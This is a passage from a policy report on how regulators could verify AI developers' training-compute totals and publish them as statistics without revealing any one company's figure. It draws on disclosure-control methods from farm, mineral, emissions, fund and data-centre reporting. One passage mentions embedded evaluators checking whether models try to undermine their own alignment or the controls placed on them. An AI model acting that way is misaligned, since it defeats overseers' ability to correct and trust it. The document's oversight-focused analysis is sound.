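Casper and colleagues also propose requiring developers to submit an itemised report that lists each activity, its purpose, the calculation behind its compute figure and any exemption claimed. This would make the choice of definition less important, because officials could recalculate every total under a new definition, including those from earlier years, which they cannot do with a single number. Itemised reports would also place a heavier burden on developers and increase the security risk, because regulators would hold more sensitive detail.

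### A hardware check

Whatever rule a developer follows, its chips set a limit on what it could have computed. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for dense 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds. For the developer with 100,000 chips and 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The inspector may be able to establish the number of chips and the dates but not the utilisation. At 25% the total would be 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50% it would be 3.8 × 10^26. It is therefore useful to work backwards and ask what utilisation a reported total implies:

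| Reported total (FLOP) | Implied utilisation | What an inspector could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^25 | 4% | Almost certainly wrong, or the chips were doing something else |
| 2.2 × 10^26 | 29% | Plausible |
| 3.1 × 10^26 | 40% | Plausible |
| 4.0 × 10^26 | 52% | High, but possible |
| 3.1 × 10^27 | 400% | Impossible |

A tenfold error in either direction stands out, but a 30% error does not, because it leaves the implied utilisation within or close to the normal range. Erben and colleagues give an even wider normal range for language models, 20% to 60%, which would allow totals from 1.5 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

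Mistaking 8-bit arithmetic for 16-bit would add an error of about a factor of two. Chip failures matter much less. They occurred about every three hours when Meta trained Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that they lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

Measured utilisation would make the check far more precise. If trustworthy logs showed that utilisation averaged between 35% and 45%, the total would have to lie between 2.7 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, within about 13% of the developer's figure. That would be precise enough to test whether a report met the EU's 30% margin.

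### What each source could confirm

No single record settles all three questions. For the run in the example, an inspector might have these:

| Source | What it could confirm | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase and inventory records | How many chips the developer had, and of what type | What the chips were doing |
| Cloud bills | About 216 million chip-hours, costing some $430 million at $2 an hour | Utilisation, and how much of the time went to training |
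| Electricity data | About 314,000 megawatt-hours, if each chip and its supporting equipment drew 1,453 watts | The number of operations |
| Training logs | Tokens processed, dates, number format and utilisation | Whether the logs are complete and genuine |
| Staff interviews | Why the developer left out a run, and which models it reused | Exact amounts |
| Whistleblowers | That a run or a teacher model is missing from the report | Anything that nobody reports |

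Cloud bills are valuable because another company produces them. Erben and colleagues point out that cloud companies already track their customers' chip use to bill them and monitor performance, and could help a regulator tell a large training run from other work. But the data give only an upper limit on the size of a run.

A cloud company's records are less independent if it belongs to the same group as the developer, as at Google. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets EU officials demand such records. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof.

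Electricity data also come from outside the developer if a utility supplies them. They are better evidence of how long the chips ran than of how much they computed, because chips still draw power while they wait for data.

Training logs are the only source in the table that could support a precise total, but the developer writes them. They can also be unwieldy, since a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure roughly every half hour. Erben and colleagues would therefore accept averages for the number of working chips, utilisation and running time instead of a log for every chip. Averages are sensible for routine reports, but an inspector investigating a suspicious total would want the underlying logs.

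Interviews and whistleblowers are most useful for finding omissions from a developer's report. An accurate log of the final run would not cover a teacher model that the developer trained a year earlier, but an engineer who worked on both would know about it and could report it through the AI Office's confidential channel.

Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models whose test scores are unusually high for their reported compute. Better training methods can also produce such scores, so a high score is only a reason to look further, not proof that compute was underreported.

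### Proving that a run took place

Researchers have been looking for evidence that does not depend on trusting the developer's records. One approach is proof-of-learning, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes in proposing a public trust to manage training data. During training, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the model's weights) and records which data it used between them. An inspector can then repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and see whether the results match closely enough.

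Repeating every step would mean repeating the whole run, so in practice the inspector has to take a sample. Suppose the developer in the example saved 3,000 checkpoints, one every 43 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill about 10 petabytes. If a tenth of the segments between checkpoints had not happened as described, an inspector who re-ran 30 random segments would find at least one bad one with a probability of:

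1 − 0.9^30 = 96%

Repeating those 30 segments would take 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the training compute of GPT-3. The inspector would need 1,000 H100s for 90 days. Shorter segments would take less compute to repeat, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints. It would also have to show the inspector its weights and data, which are among its most valuable secrets.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a monitoring system based on this idea. Software on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Developers would keep enough information about each run to show inspectors how it had produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock. The design depended on technical problems that Shavit left for others to solve. Two years later, Erben and colleagues wrote that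 the technology it required was still not available.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested ways for developers to prove which data had produced a model, and noted that such a proof could also verify the amount of data and compute. In one method, the developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use. In another, the inspector uses the fact that a model temporarily fits recently seen data unusually well. The checks caught a wide variety of false proofs, including all known attacks on proof-of-learning. But the models were far smaller than those near the legal thresholds, and the results do not show what resources the checks would require at that scale.

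*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review, still classifies cryptographic proof of training as "requires R&D". Such proof can show that the declared training took place, which sets a minimum for the total, but it can't show that the developer declared everything.

### Monitoring the chips

A developer would have to account for all of its chips to show that its reported total leaves nothing out. In compute accounting, the developer lists everything the chips did over some period, and an inspector compares the total compute used with the amount the chips could have performed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this method to prove that it had not trained a model above a compute threshold.

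Uncertain utilisation also makes a reported total hard to verify. Suppose the operator of 100,000 H100s reports 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. That covers all the chips' work if they averaged 36% utilisation, but if they averaged 50%, roughly another 10^26 FLOP is unaccounted for, about enough to reach the threshold in the American state laws. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates compute accounting as moderately feasible within a year, but does not report a test of it on a working data centre.

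*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes ways to make a reported total easier to verify. Inspectors could place power sensors outside the chips to count the hours they were active, tap the network connections between machines, and re-run random segments of the declared work. These methods are meant to let rival governments check each other's compliance with a treaty, which requires more certainty than a published statistic does. A statistical agency could rely on the power sensors alone, or even on cloud bills, if developers had little to gain from reporting a false figure.

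Another proposal is to count operations in hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would record how many operations the chip performed in a form that outsiders could check. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this design would prevent double counting and could record which data the developer used. It would address all three questions, at least for computation on chips in these enclosures. Developers would first need to buy such chips, and they would still have older ones for years.

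The experiments of 2026 tackled a narrower task, which was to recognise what a chip is doing:

- *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), from February, uses measurements of timing and memory to detect that a chip is busy, even if an inspector trusts neither the chip's software nor the computer it sits in. The signals are statistical signs of use and do not amount to a count of operations.
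- *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), from June, tests whether software can recognise training from readings that chips already provide. The dataset covers about 150 workloads, including training, running finished models and tasks unrelated to AI.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 in September. They could tell training from running a finished model, and both from other work, with 97% accuracy on models that their classifier had not seen before.

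Gargiulo and Kulp's result is encouraging because an inspector can measure power without relying on the operator's software. But the result is for one chip, and it may not hold for a cluster of 100,000 chips that constantly exchange data. An inspector who knows that a chip is training also does not know how many operations it performs. With a count of chip-hours, the inspector could work out how much of a cluster's time went to training, which a cloud bill may not show, but utilisation would still be uncertain.

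### What regulators and assessors have checked

The AI Office can already demand much of this evidence. Erben and colleagues think the office could easily compare estimates from different methods, but they acknowledge that this would not detect fraud, since the developer supplies the inputs. To verify the total directly, officials or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

The AI Office has not announced any check of reported compute totals. The US Bureau of Industry and Security published nothing about verifying the answers to its 2024 survey. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but the law does not expressly require auditors to check training compute.

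In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to give outside assessors access that no regulator is known to have. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for frontier companies to admit "embedded" evaluators with access like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay, in which Amodei describes the evaluators' role as verifying safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess the alignment of models and training processes (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended).

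Amodei also called this access the key step towards making any commitment to slow AI development verifiable. If companies stated such a commitment in FLOP, someone would have to check their totals.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. The company gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material it cannot publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. METR may therefore be able to see compute totals. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

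METR has not checked everything it is allowed to see, and it cannot publish all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but does not appear to verify the compute of any training run. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. A compute total would be an obvious thing to redact for the same reason.

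An earlier exercise covered more companies in less depth. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about the models' capabilities, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast AI was progressing. Each company then approved which of its private information METR could publish. The main items listed in the report do not include training compute.

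OpenAI's assessors have narrower assignments, and neither Apollo Research's nor Transluce's includes compute totals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

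NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. An assessor with access to only part of the company would struggle to verify a compute total, because unreported computation might be in another part.

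None of these assessors, therefore, appears to have the explicit task of checking training compute. The closest is Anthropic's plan to have independent evaluators monitor how it divides its compute, which would bring them near the records needed to check a total.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Adding compute totals to the claims that evaluators check would fit this method. A developer could claim that training a model took 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP under a named counting rule. An evaluator with the training logs, cloud bills and permission to interview staff could test that claim in far less time than it takes to judge whether a model is safe. If the developer wanted to keep the figure secret, the evaluator could confirm it to a regulator and tell the public only that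 it had done so.

Gyges doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account at all, arguing that METR is too small and too close to the company socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Social ties matter less for a compute total than for a judgement about risk, because a second auditor could repeat the calculation from the same records. But revocable authority is just as serious a problem for a compute total, because a trend series needs the same check every year and Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

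## How other industries' confidential reports become public statistics

Statistical agencies collect figures that companies keep from their rivals, such as output and sales, and publish totals that do not reveal any single company's figures. Some regulators do the same with reports they collect for supervision. In a few fields, lawmakers have made each company's figure public. Several of these arrangements have produced long trend series, mostly in industries with hundreds or thousands of reporting companies.

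### The law behind the promise

Title 13 of the United States Code lets the US Census Bureau use a company's answers only for statistics and forbids it from publishing anything that would identify those answers. The Bureau applies this ban to indirect disclosure too, so it cannot publish a table from which a reader could calculate what one company reported. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act gives similar protection to data that other federal agencies collect under a pledge of confidentiality for purely statistical use.

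Companies must answer the US Census Bureau's economic census every five years. Tax officials and regulators cannot use the answers against them, so a company gains little by misreporting. The Bureau can also check the answers against federal tax records. The EU's AI Office can rely less on the compute figures it receives, because it collects them to enforce a law, which gives a developer near a threshold a reason to underreport.

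### Three disclosure rules

Before publishing a total, an agency applies a disclosure rule to test whether the total would reveal one company's figure. Three such rules are common.

A minimum-count rule blocks publication of a total unless enough companies contribute to it, usually at least three. If only two contributed, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly.

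A dominance rule blocks publication of a total if the largest n companies account for more than k% of it. When one company produces 95% of an industry's output, the industry total is close to that company's figure, however many small rivals it has.

A p-percent rule blocks a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p%. The greatest danger is that the second-largest company will estimate the largest one's figure. It subtracts its own figure, x₂, from the total, T. What remains is the largest company's figure, x₁, plus everything the smaller companies reported. The total fails the test if:

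(T − x₁ − x₂) ÷ x₁ < p ÷ 100

The rules can give different answers. In the table, four invented industries each have a total output of 100. The minimum count is three, no company may exceed 60% of the total, and p is 10.

| Companies' output | Minimum count | Dominance | p-percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 15, 5 | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| 55, 44, 1 | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| 62, and 19 companies with 2 each | Publish | Withhold | Publish |
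| 70, 30 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

In the second industry, the company with 44 can subtract its own output from the total and get 56, which is within 2% of the leader's 55. The dominance rule doesn't block that total. It does block the third industry's total, even though a rival there could only calculate that the leader produces at most 98, which is 58% too high. Statisticians have therefore come to prefer the p-percent rule for tables of amounts. Agencies are advised to keep the values of n, k and p secret, because a reader who knew them could narrow down a hidden figure.

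A total reveals more to people who already know something about the industry. In the first example, the company with 30 can calculate only that the leader produces at most 70, which is 40% above the leader's actual output. But if it can estimate the two small companies' combined output of 20 to within 20%, or 4 units, it can also estimate the leader's output to within 4 units, or 8%. The total is then no longer safe at p = 10. A variant called the pq rule accounts for such prior knowledge. This would matter for AI developers because outsiders already publish estimates of their compute.

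Raising the minimum count can increase the risk of disclosure as well as reduce it, according to *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (2022), which also found that clearer guidance on what to publish can work better. One danger is differencing, in which a reader subtracts one published total from another. If an agency published a total for 12 companies in one table and for 11 of the same companies in another, both would pass a minimum of 10, but the difference would be the twelfth company's figure.

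### Why one hidden figure often means several

Subtraction also causes trouble within a single table. Suppose an agency wants to publish this invented table of quarry output, but only one company digs clay in the north:

| Region | Gravel | Sand | Clay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| Central | 35 | 25 | 40 | 100 |
| South | 30 | 40 | 15 | 85 |
| Total | 85 | 115 | 65 | 265 |

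If the agency hides only the northern clay figure, a reader can recover it from the row, because 80 − 20 − 50 = 10. If the agency also hides northern gravel, the reader can still use the clay column, where 65 − 40 − 15 = 10. So the agency must hide southern clay too. It must also hide southern gravel, or a reader could work out northern gravel from its column and then northern clay from its row.

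Hiding the three extra figures is called complementary suppression. With all four blank, a reader can calculate only that northern clay output is between 0 and 25. An agency has to check that this range is wide enough, and in a large table it uses software to find the combination of blanks that removes the least information. Even so, protecting one company here means withholding three figures from the public that were harmless on their own.

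### Farms and minerals

The US Department of Agriculture's farm census is a good example of these methods because it has so many respondents. The 2022 census counted about 1.9 million farms, and the department published the results in February 2024, about 13 months after 2022 ended. The department uses the p-percent rule and also withholds any total based on fewer than three farms.

The department does not treat the number of farms as sensitive, so a county table can show that two farms grow a crop while leaving the acreage blank. A farm cannot waive its protection in the farm census, but in some other surveys the department can publish a revealing figure if the respondent agrees. It renews those agreements every five years.

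Mining has far fewer companies. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs voluntary surveys of mineral producers and combines the answers with other sources. USGS's *Mineral commodity summaries 2026* (2026) covers more than 90 minerals and materials and came out on 6 February 2026, just over five weeks after the end of the year it describes. Many of the latest year's figures are estimates, which the agency revises in later editions.

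This speed does not help when there are too few producers. World lithium production rose 31% in 2025, according to a USGS press release, and US production rose too, but the agency withheld the US figures to protect proprietary data. For years a single brine operation in Nevada has supplied nearly all of the country's lithium, so a national total would have been close to one company's output. In recent editions the USGS has also left the United States out of its world lithium total, because readers could otherwise subtract the other countries' production to work out the US figure.

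The USGS has also withheld data on minerals other than lithium. *US Import Dependency and China's Share*, a chart by the think tank Third Way, marks antimony, tungsten and caesium among them. Policymakers particularly want to track these minerals, whose supply often depends on one or two companies.

The agency can publish more when a company has already disclosed its own numbers. For molybdenum, a metal used in steel, USGS uses annual or quarterly data that the mining company Freeport-McMoRan publishes, adjusts them to estimate monthly output, and rounds the results to three significant digits. The USGS table shows national production rising from about 34,000 tonnes in 2024 to about 41,000 in 2025. The AI equivalent would be a developer's securities filing, although those filings so far report compute in dollars.

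For lithium, the USGS still reports the direction of change in output. This is useful because it could show whether growth had stopped, though it reveals much less than a total.

### Greenhouse gases: individual figures by law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each facility's emissions under the facility's name. The Clean Air Act lets companies keep trade secrets in their reports to the agency confidential, but not emission data. EPA therefore does not need to check whether a total would reveal one company's emissions, because those are already public.

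About 8,200 large emitters report to EPA each year, and EPA has used their reports to compile its inventory of national emissions, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026). Facilities generally have to report if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026). Suppliers of fuels and industrial gases also report if the use of their products would release that much. The normal deadline is 31 March, and EPA has usually published the previous year's data in the autumn.

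Companies calculate their own emissions, and no outside auditor has to approve the result. EPA runs automatic checks on each report, and its staff follow up on figures that look wrong. Some inputs to the calculation, such as how much a plant produces, can be commercially sensitive. Companies enter some of these into an EPA tool that calculates the emissions, checks the result and then discards the inputs, so the agency can publish a total without holding the sensitive data.

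Carbon dioxide equivalent combines several gases by weighting each for its warming effect, and EPA has changed the weights. In 2024 it raised methane's weight from 25 to 28, so a facility that released 1,000 tonnes of methane would report 28,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent instead of 25,000 for the same emissions. Because facilities report each gas separately, an analyst can recalculate earlier years with the new weight and keep the series consistent. The itemised compute reports that Casper and colleagues propose would allow the same kind of recalculation.

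Named figures also support work that aggregates cannot, such as assigning responsibility for emissions. EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental data, uses them this way in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026).

Although the law makes the data public, EPA proposed on 16 September 2025 to end reporting for 46 categories of source. Companies in those categories would not have to report for any year after 2024, according to an EPA fact sheet (2026). The agency argues that the reporting programme has no material impact on its core mission.

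In February 2026, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* moved the deadline for 2025 reports from 31 March to 30 October. EPA told companies it expected to decide on the rest of the proposal before the new deadline. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* reports that EPA had not finalised the proposed rule by about July, and that several states were expanding their own reporting systems.

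*Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes how the oil and gas industry has tried to weaken the methane rules while keeping the federal reporting programme, which it relies on. A single change of regulation could still remove most new entries from a data series that began with 2010, much as President Trump's revocation of the 2023 AI order ended compute reporting.

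### Private funds: a regulator's secret filings

The closest parallel to what an AI regulator might do comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets and publishes statistics on private funds. Advisers to hedge funds, private equity funds and similar funds file Form PF confidentially, and the SEC collects it mainly to supervise advisers and watch for risks to the financial system. Several thousand advisers file the form. Registered advisers with less than $150 million in private-fund assets are exempt, according to the SEC's *Private Fund Statistics*.

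SEC staff publish a quarterly report from these filings. To avoid identifying any adviser or fund, they anonymise the data, then aggregate, round or mask them. Readers can see from a masked cell that a figure exists but that publishing it might reveal proprietary information. The accompanying spreadsheet goes back to the first quarter of 2013, and staff update earlier figures with each edition to reflect late or corrected filings.

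The delay is longer than for minerals. The report for the first quarter of 2025 used filings the SEC had received by 13 November, seven and a half months after the quarter ended. The gap for the third quarter was about five and a half months, judging by a passage from the later report quoted by Crane Data, which tracks money-market funds. Advisers supply the figures themselves, so the statistics are only as accurate as their filings.

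The SEC cannot publish its Form PF data in full, but its 2025 report to Congress describes how staff use the data to identify trends, shape policy and test claims about private funds, under a framework for keeping the data secure. The SEC's public statistics also report the number of funds separately from their size, showing a yearly rise of 5.1% in the number of funds and 6.7% in their gross assets. The EU's planned list of AI models could not separate number from size in this way.

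Private funds have a threshold problem similar to the one in AI law. In a statement on the form, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce points out that the thresholds have not changed since 2011, although private funds' gross assets have more than tripled since 2013 (Peirce 2026). So more advisers have to file each year, even though the SEC meant its large filers to be a small group holding a substantial share of the industry's assets.

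In April 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, proposed to raise the limits:

| | Current threshold | Proposed threshold | Fall in advisers covered | Fall in assets covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing the form at all | $150 million | $1 billion | About 43% | 2% |
| Detailed section for large hedge fund advisers | $1.5 billion | $10 billion | About 65% | 10% |

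These estimates come from *SEC, CFTC propose streamlined Form PF*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. The change would barely affect a series of total assets, while a count of advisers would fall by nearly half at once. With fewer filers, though, the SEC might have to mask more figures for narrow types of fund. The proposal would also drop some questions, including certain ones about volatility of performance, according to an SEC fact sheet. The series based on those questions would end.

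Industry groups do not seem to see the published totals as a threat. In SIFMA's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Private Credit Funds*, several trade associations expect that SEC staff will soon be able to break down private credit (lending by funds instead of banks) by strategy in the quarterly report. They say their members strongly support the greater transparency. Companies may welcome a good total for their market even if they would fight the release of their own filings.

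### The EU's data-centre database

The European Commission's database of data centres covers part of the AI industry itself. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report on every site where the computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. They file by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. The Commission then publishes totals and averages for each country and the EU as a whole.

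The regulation defines in some detail what operators have to measure. It specifies a technical standard for measuring energy consumption and where in the electrical system the meter must sit, and it requires operators to keep records of their measuring devices for at least ten years. It also allows statisticians to reuse the aggregated data for official European statistics. On paper, these rules provide a better basis for a trend than anything that exists for training compute.

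However, only about 770 sites had reported by April 2026, 36% of those that should have, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable.

Publication has also been slow. Operators had until September 2024 to submit the first reports, which covered 2023. The European Commission published its analysis in July 2025, about a year and a half after the end of 2023. It now also runs an online dashboard.

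*Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the published totals for 2025 as 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity and more than 8 million cubic metres of water. It also reports rises of 26% in electricity and 52% in water, based on incomplete data. These growth rates are hard to interpret because so many sites are missing. For example, if the share of sites reporting had risen from 30% to 36%, and the newly reporting sites were of average size, the total would have risen by 20% even if no data centre had used more power. Publishing figures only for sites that reported in both years would remove most of this problem.

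### The dispute over the secrecy clause

The Commission's first draft, in December 2023, provided for publication "in aggregated form". In early 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed the same new article, which would classify all information about individual sites as confidential. Schmidt and Joyner found that the final text of March 2024 included it almost word for word.

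Besides keeping the database private, the clause declares in advance that any site's figures affect commercial interests, which is a ground for refusing access-to-documents requests. Officials therefore have little reason to consider whether releasing a particular figure would do harm. In early 2025, a senior Commission official also reminded national authorities of their duty to keep the figures confidential.

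Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules. They were particularly concerned that it could violate the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Microsoft said it supported greater transparency while protecting confidential business information.

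The best argument for the confidentiality clause seems to be that operators might stop reporting if their individual figures became public. The Commission has made this argument only internally, according to people close to the matter. The risk is real for any collection that depends on cooperation, but 64% of eligible sites had not reported even with the clause in force. Confidentiality may have helped a little, but enforcement would probably increase reporting more.

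Opposition to the clause grew during 2026. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested the data from authorities in all 27 member states, and its *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes the result as a wall of silence. At the end of September, Lighthouse Reports took a complaint to the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee. Stanciuc reported that the committee would decide in November whether to admit the complaint.

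On 21 September the Commission published a data centre rating scheme that will make some information about each site public. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), which summarises the July draft, describes public labels, due from 15 August 2027, that grade sites from A to G on two ratios. The first is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, and the second is its water use divided by that same equipment energy. The scheme still faced two months of scrutiny in September, according to DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers*.

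The labels will help people compare efficiency but will not show scale. A site that uses 11 gigawatt-hours to run equipment consuming 10 has an energy ratio of 1.1, which earns an A. A site a hundred times as large with the same ratio also earns an A. Lighthouse Reports complains in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) that the ratios "conceal more than they reveal". The criticism is fair for anyone tracking growth, because a rapidly expanding company could keep the same grade every year.

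Checks on the data may improve. The July draft requires the Commission to review the scheme by the end of 2028 and to consider auditing or certifying part of what operators report.

### What made publication possible

| Data | Who reports | What the public sees | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US farm census | 1.9 million farms in 2022 | Counts, and totals that pass the disclosure rules | 13 months |
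| US minerals | Producers, in some cases only one | National totals for most minerals | 5 weeks |
| US greenhouse gases | 8,200 emitters | Each facility's emissions | 10 months before the 2026 postponement |
| US private funds | Several thousand advisers | Quarterly totals, some masked | 5 to 8 months |
| EU data centres | 770 sites | National and EU totals | 18 months for the first report |

A statistical agency's job is to publish. The Department of Agriculture collects farm data so that it can release totals, whereas a supervisor can do its work without publishing anything. But the SEC's example suggests that a regulator can also build a public series from confidential filings, if it chooses to and its confidentiality rules allow it to publish aggregates.

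When an agency has to keep individual figures secret, whether it can publish a total depends mostly on how many businesses report. Most farm totals can be published under the disclosure rules because no single farm dominates them, but the USGS withholds the figure for American lithium output. The EPA could publish a trend even for an industry with one company, because the law makes emissions data public. Lawmakers accepted some loss of secrecy because people living near a plant have an obvious interest in what it emits. AI developers would argue that a training run has no comparable effect on people nearby, though its electricity use might.

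A fixed definition also matters, but it is not enough. The EU database has a detailed standard for measuring energy, but its totals are still unreliable because most operators do not report.

Training runs are harder to turn into a statistical series than a mine's ore production or a power station's carbon dioxide emissions, which are regular enough for an agency to compare one period with the next. A developer might finish no very large run one year and three the next. If an agency counted each run's total compute on the day it ended, moving one completion date from December to January could turn a year of growth into a decline. Spreading the compute over the months in which the developer used it would smooth the series, but the series would then measure how much training developers did in each period and would no longer show how large their biggest models were.

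## What an aggregate compute statistic could show with few developers

Suppose a regulator knew how much compute each large developer had used to train its biggest model of the year and wanted to publish the total. Whether the total would keep each developer's figure confidential depends more on how much compute remains after subtracting the two largest figures than on how many developers report.

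### Totals for three developers and for five

In a hypothetical industry, three developers report 50, 30 and 3 units of compute, for a total of 83. The developer with 30 subtracts its own figure and gets 53. Because the third developer is so small, 53 is only 6% above the largest developer's actual figure. A p-percent rule set at 10 would block the total, even though it combines figures from three companies.

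Suppose instead that five developers report 50, 30, 12, 5 and 3, for a total of 100. The same subtraction, 100 minus 30, gives 70, which is 40% above the largest developer's 50, so the total passes.

A total can also pass with only three developers if they are close in size. If they report 50, 45 and 40, the second developer can subtract its own 45 from the total of 135, but the remaining 90 overstates the leader's figure by 80% because it includes the third developer's 40. The real frontier may look more like this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had computing capacity in the same range at the end of 2025, although capacity is not the same as the size of a training run.

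The regulator would also have to decide which companies to count as one developer. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), a guide to protecting confidential data in published statistics, recommends combining the figures of companies in the same group before testing a total. If one group owned the developers with 30, 12 and 5 units, it would know 47 of the 100 units and could again work out that the leader had 53.

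### What rivals already know

The five-developer total is safe only if the second developer knows little about the three smaller ones, which together used 20 units. Under the pq rule in the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, a total is unsafe if:

smaller developers' combined compute < (p ÷ q) × leader's compute

The second developer can estimate that combined compute to within q percent. If p is 10, the total fails when q is below 25.

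| What the second developer knows about the three smaller ones | Largest error in its estimate of the leader | Result at p = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 units, or 40% | Publish |
| Their combined compute to within 50% | 10 units, or 20% | Publish |
| Their combined compute to within 20% | 4 units, or 8% | Withhold |
| The 12 exactly, and the other two combined to within 50% | 4 units, or 8% | Withhold |
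| The 12 and the 5 exactly | 3 units, or 6% | Withhold |

Public estimates alone are seldom accurate enough to cause a problem, since even one that Epoch AI labels "Confident" can be wrong by a factor of three. Figures that the smaller developers publish themselves pose a greater risk. If the developers with 12 and 5 both disclose their totals, the rival can subtract those too and arrive at 53 again.

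Outsiders could easily subtract the figures they know from a published total to estimate what the remaining developers used. IBM and Writer are the only companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that disclose the compute for their final training runs, while the developers of the models thought to use the most compute are the least open about it. Outsiders can also calculate the training compute of many open models. A regulator might therefore have to withhold a total because small developers had published enough to reveal their own compute. Cloud companies that train their own models may know even more, because some of their rivals rent chips from them.

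Consent could solve the problem, as it does in some US farm surveys. If the leader in the three-developer example accepted the risk of disclosure, the regulator would only have to protect the other two. The leader could subtract its own 50 from the total of 83 and estimate the second developer's compute at 33. That estimate would be exactly 10% too high, so the total would just pass. A company that wanted to advertise its lead might consent.

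### Why the largest run is the hardest to publish

Most people follow the trend in compute used for the largest training run, which is also the figure that disclosure rules protect most. Publishing that figure without the developer's name would do little to hide whose run it was, because every rival would know it was not its own and outsiders would have only a few companies to guess from.

A total protects the leader only if it is a poor guide to the leader's figure. Here are two possible second years for the five developers:

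| | Developers' figures | Total | Growth of total | Growth of largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50, 30, 12, 5, 3 | 100 | – | – |
| Second year, leader pulls ahead | 100, 30, 12, 5, 3 | 150 | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| Second year, others catch up | 50, 50, 50, 30, 20 | 200 | 2-fold | None |

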